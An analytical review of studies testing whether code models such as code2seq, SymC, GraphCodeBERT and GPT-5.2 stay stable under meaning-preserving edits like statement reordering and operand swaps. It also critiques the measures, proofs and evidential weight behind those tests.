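An older study shows that measured stability depends heavily on whether researchers count changed answers or changes in correctness. Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested two small networks, code2vec and code2seq, on naming Java methods. One of their seven edits swaps two independent statements. They trained each network on three collections of code and made hundreds of thousands of these swaps.

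The swaps changed between 57% and 72% of code2vec's answers, depending on the training data, and between 44% and 57% of code2seq's. Both networks were most stable when they had trained on the largest collection. By this measure even the best version of code2seq looks hopeless, since swapping two unrelated lines changed its answer almost half the time. But most of its answers were wrong to begin with:

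| Effect of the swap on code2seq's answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Right before and after | 14.8% |
| Right before, wrong after | 2.7% |
| Wrong before, right after | 2.8% |
| Same wrong answer before and after | 41.7% |
| Different wrong answer after | 38.0% |

The accuracy of code2seq was 17.5% before the swaps and 17.6% after them. Accuracy alone understates how sensitive the network is to statement order, but the number of changed answers overstates it, because most changes were from one wrong name to another. Code2seq probably couldn't name those methods well in any order. The most useful figure is the share of right answers that it lost, which was 2.7 of the original 17.5 percentage points, or about 15%.

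That share can be high even when accuracy improves. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, renaming the identifiers in hardware designs raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, but the model failed 19.5% of the cases it had previously got right. It failed 27% of its previously correct cases after an even smaller edit that only added parentheses.

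### Noise without any edit

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets a certain program right 90% of the time, and its wrong answers almost never match. Two runs on the unedited program will agree about 81% of the time. A researcher who swaps two lines between the runs will therefore measure a stability of about 81% even if the swap has no effect.

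A model that fails a test once may pass when the same test is repeated. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) took 99,099 cases from language tasks in which a harmless edit had apparently caused a model to fail, and ran each one nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in half of them or fewer. Results may vary less between runs on code than on ordinary language, but a single changed answer is weak evidence of instability.

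Average accuracy is much steadier, because random gains and losses largely cancel out. *CodeCrash* (2025) repeated tests on CRUXEval problems three times, and the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was mostly below one percentage point. Chance therefore can't explain the 23-point drop for GPT-5.2.

The average mutation effect doesn't have this advantage. It ignores the direction of each change, so random gains can't offset random losses. If a model solved a problem half the time and researchers collected ten completions for each version, the two pass rates would differ by about 18 percentage points on average, even if the versions were identical. Hooda and colleagues set the models' *temperature*, which controls randomness, to 0, and this should have removed most of the noise. But they also averaged over ten completions per problem, which would be pointless if all ten were the same,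 so some part of the 4.76% to 13.45% may be noise. Noise might also explain part of the advantage of larger models, if they solve the same problems more reliably from run to run.

A model's answers can vary even when the code stays the same, so a stability test should measure that variation too. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o mini translated C programs to Rust. The researchers compared 51 kinds of code change with "Identity" runs on unedited code, and most of the changes gave results close to those of the Identity runs.

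In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Each agent tried to fix each bug 20 times in the original code and once in each of 20 rewritten versions. The rewrites included operand swaps but not statement reordering. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Three bugs accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

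Even 20 attempts per version couldn't establish which particular bugs had become harder. With that many attempts, only a difference of around 25 points is distinguishable from noise. Just 14 of 432 individual comparisons showed a difference that large, and chance alone could produce that many. A test with one run per version can therefore provide some evidence about a model's average stability, but very little about whether the model is stable on any given program.

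### Prompts, settings and missing programs

Some of GPT-5.2's drop may have little to do with rewriting code. Spiess and colleagues also tried a different prompt that told the models to pay attention to data types and to report any exception the code would raise. On the original programs and inputs, this prompt alone cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.12% to 76.17%, which is almost the same as its accuracy after the code rewrites (76.40%) and in a separate test that renamed variables (75.75%).

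The new prompt also made GPT-5.2 look robust. With the old prompt, its accuracy fell by 19.5 points when the researchers replaced the original inputs with new ones. With the new prompt, it fell by only 0.2 points, from 76.17% to 75.98%. The drop shrank because GPT-5.2 did worse on the original inputs, not because it did better on the new ones. Only some of its errors came from the prompt leading it to predict exceptions that didn't occur.

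These very different changes all lower GPT-5.2's score to between 75% and 80%. That range may be roughly its real ability under these settings, and something about the exact original benchmark may have raised its score to 99%. Memorisation is an obvious possible explanation, which a later section examines. Either way, the 23-point drop is poor evidence that operand swaps and loop conversions are especially confusing.

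The default settings may also have put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage. It did worse than the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano on both rewritten programs and new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it more robust. A simpler explanation would be that the two models did different amounts of reasoning before answering under the default settings, but the published results don't show which explanation is right.

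On unedited CRUXEval programs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored 86.0% and 76.8% in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), whereas both scored 99.24% for Spiess and colleagues. The prompts differed, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also gave the models up to five attempts with feedback, which ought to have raised the scores. When the way of asking can move a score by more than 20 points, only comparisons within a study mean much.

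Even those can mislead if the edited set contains fewer programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made five kinds of change to programs, one at a time, including renaming variables and mirroring comparisons, but not reordering statements. Loop unrolling, which writes out the last one or two rounds of a loop separately, caused the largest drops. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it reduced GPT-5.2's score from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%.

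But a program without a loop has nothing to unroll, and the researchers don't say how many programs each change could apply to. If they calculated the percentages over all the programs in the benchmark, a model would lose a point for every program that had no unrolled version. That would explain why two different models both ended up just under 30%. Their conclusion that these models lack "true semantic understanding" relies heavily on drops like these, which may be much smaller than they appear.

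### Bundled changes and the missing test

When researchers combine several kinds of edit, they can't tell from the overall result which kind caused the problem. CETBench, the equivalence-checking benchmark from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, is one of the few recent benchmarks that include statement reordering as a separate type of edit. In the simplest case, the researchers start with two identical copies of a program and make one to five harmless edits, choosing from seven types.

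GPT-5.1 recognised all of the identical pairs as equivalent before the edits and 90.5% of them afterwards, compared with 97% for the older GPT-4o and 98.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Reordering might account for all of GPT-5.1's errors or none of them, because the edits were applied in bundles. If every type of edit is equally likely, only about 36% of the bundles contain a reordering, and most of those contain other edits too. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on one type of edit at a time and found that it struggled with various types other than renaming. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is of limited use for judging newer models.

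As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that takes a current frontier model, changes nothing but the order of independent statements, and checks its output predictions. The designers of SymC measured how often such swaps change the answers of older models, as the next section describes. Other recent work comes close in different ways:

- Chen and colleagues reorder whole functions and classes, not the statements inside them.
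- *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) covers operand swaps, in a bug-fixing task.
- *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) has results for GPT-5.4, a newer model than the others here. Its accuracy at judging whether a code change was safe stayed about the same after small edits, such as adding a comment, a variable or a class.
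- *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) isolates order most cleanly, with 100 problems in each of three settings and 50 orderings of the rules in each problem. But these are synthetic maths problems, and the 16 models have at most 8 billion parameters.

Today's best models haven't been tested directly, so one can only guess how stable they are. Their stability would probably be close to 100% on functions as short as CRUXEval's, at least if they can reason before answering. Gemini 3 Pro, which is about a year old, got 95.79% of the rewritten programs right, and swapping independent statements was the least disruptive change for nearly all the models Hooda and colleagues tested. Long programs might be harder, because Rabin and Alipour found that their networks generally changed their answers more often as methods got longer. It isn't known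 whether this is true of modern models.

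## Can a model be stable without working out what the code does?

Very simple models can be perfectly stable under legal reordering. Five such models could each answer 7 for the original six-line example, both of its legal reorderings, and all 117 breaking reorderings. That answer is right for the original and the legal reorderings but wrong for every breaking one.

One model always answers 7, whatever the program, like the bug detector mentioned earlier that always replies "no bug".

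Another model treats a program as an unordered set of lines. Its input includes `a = 3` and `c = a + b`, but not which comes first, so it has to give the same answer for all 120 orders of the assignments. If someone trained it on random shuffles of this program, its best answer would be "crashes", which is right for 104 of the 120 orders, rather than 7.

A third sorts the lines alphabetically and looks up the answer in a table of known programs. For the six-line example, the sorted text is

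```
a = 3
a = a * 2
b = 5
b = b - 1
c = a + b
return c - b
```

and the table entry is 7. Sorting has moved `b = b - 1` above `c = a + b`, so this text is itself a breaking reordering and would return 6. If the model ran the sorted text instead of looking it up, it would answer 6 for every order. It would then be perfectly stable, wrong about the original and both legal reorderings, and right about six of the breaking ones.

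A model could also read only a function's name. If the six lines are in a function called `seven`, it answers 7. This can work well on real code. Given a function called `largest` and the input [4, 9, 2], the model answers 9 without reading the body, and it would be right on new inputs too. Reordering the body can't change its answer.

The last model, from the earlier table, repeats a remembered answer. A single swap makes it fail if it needs an exact match to recognise a program, but barely matters if it uses the most similar program it remembers. In the second case, its stability could still drop on long programs with many reordered lines, because they might no longer resemble anything it remembers. A later section discusses whether coding agents depend on a familiar layout, which Chen and colleagues designed their reorderings to test.

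### A real model that can't see order

Real models can ignore order too. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier to find security flaws in functions using only word counts. Moving lines around doesn't change those counts, so the classifier is stable under every reordering, including those that break dependencies.

The classifier's F1 score combines the share of flagged functions that are flawed with the share of flawed functions that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1. On the BigVul dataset, the classifier scored 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published model. On Devign it scored 0.62 against 0.68, but on DiverseVul it scored only 0.11 against 0.48.

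The Devign score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that flagged every function would score about 0.63. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) reports that 45.6% of the functions in that dataset have flaws. The BigVul score of 0.86 is more striking, since flagging every function would reach it only if about three-quarters of them were flawed.

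Risse and colleagues also checked by hand whether the flaws could be identified from the function alone. All 151 genuine flaws in their sample depended on something outside the function, such as whether its callers check for a zero before passing it in. A model that sees only the function can't establish that such a flaw exists, however well it understands the code. High scores on these datasets must therefore come at least partly from other clues. A model that relied on word counts would score well on both accuracy and stability, though this doesn't prove that the best published models work that way.

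### SymC: stability built into the network

A reordering that breaks dependencies would show that any of these models ignores statement order. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SymC, a model designed to be stable specifically under reorderings that preserve dependencies, so this test is less likely to show whether SymC works out what the code does.

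SymC is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, then updates these numbers through *attention*, which calculates how much weight every other piece should have in the update. Attention alone doesn't account for order, so if the pieces change places, their updated numbers change places in the same way and are otherwise identical. Ordinary language models therefore add information about each piece's position in the text, while SymC adds information about dependencies instead.

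Before the network receives a program, a script works out its dependence graph. For any two statements, it finds their closest common ancestor in the graph and measures the longest path of arrows from there to each statement. Half of the network's attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side, add one of these distances to their scores, and the other half add the other. SymC also numbers the words, but the count restarts at 1 in each statement, so it doesn't indicate which statement comes first. To name a function, SymC averages the numbers for all the pieces, so their order doesn't affect the result.

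The proof that this makes SymC stable is short if each statement has a single column of numbers. Let *X* be the matrix of these columns in text order, *D* the matrix of distances, and *Q*, *K* and *V* the weights that the network learns in training. Leaving out a scaling factor, attention calculates

A(*X*, *D*) = *VX* · softmax((*KX*)ᵀ(*QX*) + *D*)

where ᵀ turns rows into columns and softmax converts scores into weights that add up to 1. Reordering the statements replaces *X* with *XP*, where *P* is a matrix of 0s and 1s that shuffles the columns. If the reordering is legal, the distances between statements stay the same, but the rows and columns of *D* are in a new order, so *D* becomes *P*ᵀ*DP*. Then

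A(*XP*, *P*ᵀ*DP*) = *VXP* · softmax(*P*ᵀ[(*KX*)ᵀ(*QX*) + *D*]*P*)

= *VXP* · *P*ᵀ softmax((*KX*)ᵀ(*QX*) + *D*) *P*

= A(*X*, *D*)*P*

The second line holds because shuffling the scores before or after softmax gives the same weights. The third holds because shuffling and then unshuffling changes nothing, so *PP*ᵀ cancels out. The result is the old output with its columns shuffled, and the average of the columns doesn't depend on their order.

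The proof holds for any values of *Q*, *K* and *V*. Pei and colleagues note that SymC imposes its constraints "regardless of training". A SymC network with random weights would output meaningless function names, but it would output the same name after each of these reorderings, so it would score 100% on stability without any training.

An untrained SymC can even react to reorderings that break dependencies. Moving `b = b - 1` above `c = a + b` reverses an arrow in the graph, which changes the distances and will usually change the network's output. That change comes from the script's dependency analysis, so it doesn't show that the model has worked out that the order matters.

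### What SymC's results show

Pei and colleagues trained SymC to name functions from ten real Java projects and tested it on an eleventh. They made one to four swaps of independent statements in each test function. F1 here measures how well the words in the proposed name match those in the real one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows SymC and six of the nine models they compared it with.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after four swaps | Answers changed by one swap | Answers changed by four swaps |
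|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 6% | 14% |
| Code Llama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 42% | 43% |
| CodeT5 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 9% | 16% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.8 | 20.6 | 13% | 31% |
| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4% | 7% |

GGNN, an older network that works on graphs of code, was the most stable model after SymC, but the names it predicted were almost always wrong. GPT-4 was among the least stable, yet its F1 barely changed. Ranking these models by stability would put GGNN far above GPT-4, which is clearly the wrong order.

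GPT-4's changed answers may be mostly the run-to-run noise described earlier. If the swaps were the cause, four swaps should change more answers than one, as they did for GraphCodeBERT, but GPT-4's rate of changed answers hardly rose. Code Llama's changed answers may also be mostly noise.

With two swaps, 0.1% of SymC's answers changed rather than 0%, which the researchers attributed to rounding because they stored numbers in only 16 bits. The guarantee also covers only reordering. Other meaning-preserving edits, including renamed variables and unrolled loops that the researchers had chosen to confuse a different model, changed 26% of SymC's answers, compared with 47% to 51% for three older models.

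SymC also had the highest F1 in the table, although it was one of the smaller models and had not been pretrained on code. Building in the right kind of stability therefore seems to help a model learn, and one experiment suggests why. The task was to identify which region of memory each instruction in a compiled program uses. The researchers compared SymC, which uses distances in the dependence graph, with two other versions of the network. One used distances in the text, and the other set all distances to the same value, so that they carried no information about order. SymC's F1 was 14.5% higher than the equal-distance version's and 36.4% higher than the text-distance version's.

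The version with equal distances is as stable under legal reorderings as SymC itself, so a stability test would not detect SymC's 14.5% advantage. That advantage presumably comes from the graph's information about the program. The information may contribute more than 14.5%, because the researchers say they changed only the distances. If so, the version with equal distances still received a count of the arrows entering and leaving each statement, and that count depends on the order of the code.

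### Gaps in the published proof

The proof above is more general than the published one. Pei and colleagues prove that SymC is stable under *automorphisms* of the graph, which are rearrangements of its nodes that leave the pattern of arrows unchanged. They assume that *D* stays the same after a reordering, rather than becoming *P*ᵀ*DP*.

That leaves out most legal reorderings. In the six-line example, swapping `a = 3` and `b = 5` isn't an automorphism, because only `a = 3` has an arrow to `a = a * 2`. The graph's only automorphism leaves every node where it is, so the theorem as published covers neither of the program's legal reorderings.

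A program with two separate chains shows the same gap:

```
1: a = 3
2: b = a * 2
3: x = 5
4: y = x + 1
```

Line 1 has to come before line 2, and line 3 before line 4. This allows six orders: 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124, 3142 and 3412. But the dependency graph has only two automorphisms, leaving every line in place (1234) and swapping the two chains (3412).

The trouble comes from using group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which requires that one allowed rearrangement followed by another always gives an allowed result. Legal reorderings don't always meet this requirement. Swapping the middle two lines turns 1234 into 1324, and moving the last two lines to the front turns 1234 into 3412. Both results are legal. But doing the swap and then the move gives 2413, where line 2 uses `a` before line 1 has set it.

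SymC is still stable under all six orders. The script builds a new graph from the reordered text, with the same statements and arrows, so the distance matrix *D* becomes *P*ᵀ*DP*, which has the same entries with the rows and columns reordered. The more general proof needs nothing else. (Lines in different chains have no common ancestor, so the script has to give them a default distance, which the proof requires only to be independent of the order of the text.) The right concept is the graph isomorphism that Horwitz and colleagues used, because an automorphism maps a graph only to itself.

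Another of the paper's claims can't be repaired this way. Ideally, the researchers would use a graph with arrows only for the connections that matter when the program runs, but identifying exactly those connections is impractical. They instead use the dependence graph, which has all of those arrows and possibly some extra ones. They claim that a graph with extra arrows has every symmetry of the smaller graph, so a guarantee for the larger graph would also cover the smaller one.

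A three-node graph shows that this is false. With no arrows, all six ways of rearranging the nodes are automorphisms. Adding an arrow from node 1 to node 2 leaves only the automorphism that keeps every node in place. Adding another from node 1 to node 3 makes swapping nodes 2 and 3 an automorphism again. Adding arrows can therefore either remove automorphisms or create them.

This matters in practice because SymC's script cautiously treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so SymC is guaranteed to be stable only under reorderings that the script recognises as legal. In a program consisting of `x[0] = 1`, `y[0] = 2` and `n = 3`, where `x` and `y` are different lists, all six orders are legal. But the script draws an arrow between the first two lines, so the guarantee covers only the three orders that keep them in sequence, and SymC might change its answer for the other three.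 The researchers acknowledge that their analysis "may overlook potential symmetries", which is correct but contradicts their claim about extra arrows.

### Stability through training

A more common way to make a model stable is to train it on several versions of the same program. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) describes a method that does this with contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar internal representations to rewritten versions of one program and different representations to different programs. The resulting models were more robust on tasks that compare pieces of code and did as well as before or better on standard tests.

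Training must also reward the model for representing different programs differently. If it rewarded only similarity, a model could most easily succeed by representing every program identically, like the model that always answers 7. Even with both rewards, training doesn't teach a model to distinguish a program from a broken version of it unless the training examples include broken versions.

Ordinary training may have some of the same effect. Pei and colleagues point out that large code collections probably contain many equivalent programs, and some of these presumably differ only in statement order. A general-purpose model could become stable this way without anyone intending it.

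He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLICEFORMER*, used reordered code to teach a model about dependencies. Their task was program slicing, picking out the statements that can affect a given variable at a given line. Before training a small model on slices, they trained it on about a million functions to produce versions with independent statements swapped. They also trained it to restore hidden code from the statements connected to it. The finished system got 92.20% of Java slices and 83.15% of Python slices exactly right, compared with 87.24% and 77.24% for the same base model trained only on slices.

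Reordering probably accounts for only a small part of these gains. The system also restricts the model's output to words from the original program. When the researchers removed one component at a time, this restriction and the hidden-code exercise mattered most.

Their published algorithm for making the swaps also fails to check the lines between the two statements it exchanges. It checks that the statements are in the same basic block and that no data passes directly between them. In the six-line example, four pairs of assignments have no variable in common. Exchanging `b = 5` with either `a = 3` or `a = a * 2` is harmless. But exchanging `a = 3` with `b = b - 1` makes the program crash, and exchanging `a = a * 2` with `b = b - 1` makes it return 3. If the researchers' code follows the published algorithm, some of the supposedly equivalent programs in their training data weren't equivalent.

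Risse and Böhme tested whether stability learned from one kind of change carries over to others. They used six small models that detect security flaws, two datasets and eleven kinds of harmless change. They edited the test programs in one way and trained the models on programs edited either the same way or a different way.

Editing only the test programs reduced accuracy on the Devign functions by 2.5 percentage points on average. Training with the same kind of edit cut the drop to 0.7 points, but training with a different kind increased it to 3.2. On the other dataset, F1 fell by 4.3 points when only the test programs were edited, 0.8 after training with the same kind of edit and 5.9 after training with a different kind. On average across the six models, training with the same kind of edit restored 69.0% of the lost score on one dataset and 66.2% on the other, while training with a different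 kind increased the drop by 30.2% and 77.5%.

On the Devign functions, the extra loss behind those last percentages is less than one point of accuracy. More importantly, training on a different edit didn't help at all. Training on a random mix of the other edits recovered some of the loss, though, perhaps because several of the edits are similar, such as those that add different kinds of comment.

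The study doesn't test dependency-preserving statement reordering. Two of its edits are labelled "Statement Reordering", but one reorders a function's parameters and the other moves the function's code into a separate function. The models are also much smaller than current ones, and larger models trained on more varied code may generalise better. Still, the results are a good reason to test a model on kinds of change it wasn't trained to ignore.

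### Is knowing the dependencies a kind of understanding?

One could reply that learning which lines are independent requires some knowledge of what code does. A model that allows `a = 3` and `b = 5` to be swapped, but not `c = a + b` and `b = b - 1`, must track which variables each line reads and changes. He and colleagues make this argument for their swapping exercise, which they say "forces the model to learn which statements are data-independent".

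The reply seems right about models that know which lines affect which, since a programmer without that knowledge would struggle. But stability under legal reorderings doesn't show that a model has it. The word-count classifier is stable without it, and SymC gets it from a script.

Dependencies also don't determine what a program returns. Suppose `a = a * 2` in the six-line example becomes `a = a + 2`. Every line still reads and writes the same variables, so the dependence graph is unchanged and the same three orders are legal. But `a` is now 5 instead of 6, and the program returns 6 instead of 7. A model that used only the dependencies could sort every reordering of both programs into legal and illegal without being able to work out what either program returns.

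A model could use this knowledge without ever calculating anything. It would sort the lines alphabetically as far as the dependencies allow, then look up the sorted program in a table. All the legal orders of a program would lead to the same entry, and orders that break a dependency would lead to other entries. With a large enough table, the model would be right about every version of the six-line example, but it would have no answer for a program that wasn't in the table.

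### How much should stability change a belief?

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should shift someone's belief that a model understands code:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | understands) / P(result | doesn't understand)

The fraction on the right is called the *likelihood ratio*. If it is close to 1, the result is about equally likely either way and should barely change anyone's mind.

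Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models that understand code pass a stability test and 5% fail because of slips. Suppose also that 60% of models that don't understand code pass because they use some shortcut that harmless swaps don't disturb, and the other 40% fail. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58 for a pass and 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 for a failure.

| Belief before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
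|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 3% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% |
| 80% | 86% | 33% |

With these numbers, a failure is much more informative than a pass.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, because the results aren't independent. A model whose shortcut ignores harmless swaps will pass ten tests as easily as one. Treating ten passes as independent would give a likelihood ratio of about 99, but if 60% of the models without understanding always pass, the ratio can never exceed 1 / 0.60 = 1.67. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the model understands should never go above 62.5%, however many legal reorderings it passes.

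The 60% figure should also depend on what is known about the model. For SymC it should be 100%, at least for the reorderings its guarantee covers, because the network passes whether or not it has learned anything. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the result is not evidence either way. For a model trained on reordered code, the figure should be close to 100%. If a model uses ordinary text positions and has rarely seen the same program in two different orders, stability would be harder to achieve by accident and would be stronger evidence of understanding.

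Passing a stricter test would be much stronger evidence of understanding. Suppose the test uses unfamiliar programs, includes reorderings that break dependencies, and requires the right result for every version. If 90% of models that understand code pass and only 5% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a pass should raise the probability that a model understands code from 50% to about 95%.

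## Does swapping operands separate meaning from familiar wording?

Swapping operands can be a stricter test than reordering statements if the model has to restore a hidden operator, because the swap sometimes changes the right answer. In a *plain swap*, such as changing `a == b` to `b ? a`, the answer is still `==`, so a model that ignores operand order passes. In a *mirrored swap*, such as changing `low <= high` to `high ? low`, the answer becomes `>=`, so that model fails because it still answers `<=`.

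This test works only if researchers hide the operator. If a model is given `high >= low` in full and predicts what the program returns, a mirrored swap doesn't change the right answer, so the test becomes an ordinary stability test.

### The hidden-operator experiment

Ahmed and colleagues used both kinds of swap in their operator experiments. They took Java conditions from the test portion of CodeSearchNet, a public code collection with duplicates removed. The hidden operator was always `==`, `!=`, `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=`. Because function calls can have side effects, they dropped cases like `f(a) > b` but kept cases like `f(a) > 5`. This left 9,126 of the 9,377 conditions.

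They tested two small code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which date from 2020 and 2021, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on English text.

| Model | Right on original | Right on swapped | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 95.32% | 92.14% | 90.66% |
| CodeBERT | 93.47% | 87.97% | 86.83% |
| RoBERTa | 52.57% | 12.95% | 10.40% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that code models learn what code computes. They argue that several operators would be grammatical in each gap, so something about the meaning must be guiding the choice. They also stress that the models learned this from program text, without seeing any outputs. CodeBERT is the better example of learning from text, because GraphCodeBERT's training included graphs of how values pass between variables.

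However, about 84% of the conditions used `==` or `!=`, so most of the swaps were plain ones. The picture changes when GraphCodeBERT's results are split by the correct operator:

| Correct operator | Right where programmers wrote it | Right where a swap produced it |
|---|---|---|
| `==` | 97% | 98% |
| `!=` | 98% | 97% |
| `<` | 92% | 60% |
| `>` | 76% | 67% |
| `<=` | 58% | 40% |
| `>=` | 72% | 11% |

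These percentages come from the published counts, which cover 8,581 conditions. Ahmed and colleagues report an F-score above 0.73 for every operator except `<=` and `>=`, but their counts give 0.53 for `<` after a swap. Across the last four operators, accuracy fell from 84% to 59%. A model that repeated GraphCodeBERT's original answers would have scored at least 81% on the swapped code, so the 92.14% is much less impressive than it looks.

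But GraphCodeBERT didn't just repeat its earlier answers. In 828 conditions, the swap turned `<` into `>`. GraphCodeBERT got about 92% of these right before the swap, so repeating its answers would have left it with at most about 8% right afterwards. It got about 67% right. That is good evidence that the model takes operand order into account, at least for the most common mirrored swap. It did far worse when `<=` became `>=`, getting only 10 of 88 right.

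### Rare wording is harder

GraphCodeBERT's errors on mirrored swaps could occur only because the swapped form is rarer. Programmers usually write `i < n` and rarely `n > i`, so training data contains far fewer examples of the second form. The errors therefore don't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the code.

Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Do Programmers Prefer Predictable Expressions in Code?*, measured how much rarer such forms are. They trained language models on popular Java and Python projects, then compared the *surprisal* of expressions from other projects with that of rewritten versions that meant the same thing. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a piece of text, so one extra bit means that the text is half as probable.

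The simplest model predicts each token, such as a name or an operator, from the five before it. Swapping the two sides of an addition or multiplication typically raised the model's surprisal by about 0.75 bits per token. Swapping the two sides of a comparison raised it by about 1.2 bits in Java and 1.7 in Python, which makes each token roughly 2.3 and 3.3 times less probable. A small transformer also assigned higher probability to the order programmers had chosen.

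People have similar preferences. Casalnuovo and colleagues showed 59 programmers pairs of equivalent Java lines and asked which they preferred. The majority agreed with the transformer on 81% of the pairs with swapped comparisons and 75% of those with swapped arithmetic. For each extra bit of surprisal in the rewritten line, the odds of choosing the original were about 1.11 times higher. These programmers presumably knew that `i + 1` equals `1 + i`, so someone can prefer the familiar order and still understand both. But the study didn't measure mistakes, so it doesn't show that people get swapped conditions wrong more often.

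RoBERTa's score fell by about 40 points after the swap, but the correct answer changed in only about 16% of the conditions. Those changes can explain at most about 16 points of the fall, so at least 23 points must come from swaps that left the correct answer the same. Always answering `==` would have scored about 49% both before and after. RoBERTa's drop is therefore mostly a failure to cope with unusual word order, and the code models' advantage over it may largely reflect how much more code they had seen.

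A mirrored swap also changes the operator, and some operators are rarer than others. Rarity seemed to matter for StarCoder when researchers reversed `if` conditions, but it can't fully explain GraphCodeBERT's results. For each of the four ordering operators, GraphCodeBERT did worse when a swap had produced the operator than when a programmer had written it. The unusual order of the operands, or a failure to work out what the condition should be, must account for the rest.

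Ahmed and colleagues answer the objection that their models rely on familiar text by measuring the surprisal of the hidden operator, which they call entropy. After an operand swap, it doubled for GraphCodeBERT, from 0.17 to 0.35, but accuracy fell by only 3 points. They argue that if the model were just choosing familiar sequences, its accuracy should have fallen more when the text became less familiar.

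The trouble with this argument is that accuracy depends only on which operator the model ranks first. Suppose the swap raises the right operator's surprisal from 0.17 to 0.35 nats, which lowers its probability from about 84% to about 70%. The model is less confident but still ranks the right operator first, so its accuracy doesn't change. It could still prefer that operator because of a familiar pattern that the swap only weakened.

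Researchers could separate rarity from meaning by using conditions where the programmer wrote the rarer order. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that swapping the operands of an unusual expression raises its surprisal less than swapping those of a common one, and sometimes lowers it. If a model still did worse when the swap produced the more common form, rarity couldn't be the reason.

### Branch swaps and local clues

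The other main experiment by Ahmed and colleagues is a harder test. It uses the branch swap described earlier, which always changes the right answer, for example from `<` to `>=`. RoBERTa got both the original and swapped versions right in 1.88% of cases, compared with 59.04% for CodeBERT and 65.19% for GraphCodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from 87.97% to 68.34% with the swap.

Again, the model did much better on some operators than on others. After the branch swap, it was right about 80% of the time when the answer was `==` or `!=`, but only 23% of the time for the other four operators. Before the swap, it had been right about 58% of the time on those four. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it often could not determine whether to include the equals sign, and so chose `>` instead of `>=`. It may also have often repeated the old operator. The published counts don't show which error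 was more common.

The good results on `==` and `!=` could come from a fairly simple habit. Consider this code, in which `x` may be null, meaning that it holds no object:

```
if (x == null) { return 0; }
else { return x.size(); }
```

With the branches exchanged, the first branch uses `x`. Programmers seldom use a variable just after finding that it's null, so `!=` is a good guess whatever the rest of the program does. A model could make this guess because it has learned that using a null value causes an error, which is arguably a small piece of knowledge about what code does. It could also have learned the pattern from the text without connecting it to any error.

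Ahmed and colleagues tested how much of the program GraphCodeBERT needed to predict the hidden operator. Given only the ten tokens after the operator, it was still correct on 78.88% of the original conditions and 73.83% of the operand-swapped ones, even though its input didn't include the left operand. Short patterns are evidently enough for most of these conditions. They may be less useful for mirrored swaps, but the published figures don't separate those from the other swaps.

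GraphCodeBERT needed more context for branch swaps. With ten following tokens, it got both versions right in 30.71% of cases, less than half its rate with the whole function. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that the code after a condition helped more than the code before it, and that a human programmer would look there too. This supports their view that the model uses relevant parts of the program, though it could get the same result by matching longer patterns.

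GraphCodeBERT didn't rely mainly on variable names. Replacing them with names like `var1` and `var2` lowered its branch-swap score, which measures how often it gets both branch versions right, only from 65.19% to 64.64%. Accuracy on swapped operands fell further, from 92.14% to 87.54%. Moving the condition out of the `if` and into a separate variable had a larger effect, lowering the branch-swap score to 52.52%.

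They also searched the training data for the exact conditions used in the branch-swap test:

| Found in the training data | Share of cases | Right on original | Right on swapped | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 55.0% | 84.3% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Original only | 7.2% | 83.7% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| Swapped only | 2.5% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| Both versions | 35.4% | 93.9% | 87.2% | 85.0% |

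The top row is the best evidence for their view. GraphCodeBERT got both versions right in 53.1% of cases where neither condition appeared in its training data, so memorization of exact conditions can't explain this result. Always choosing the most common operator would have scored 0%.

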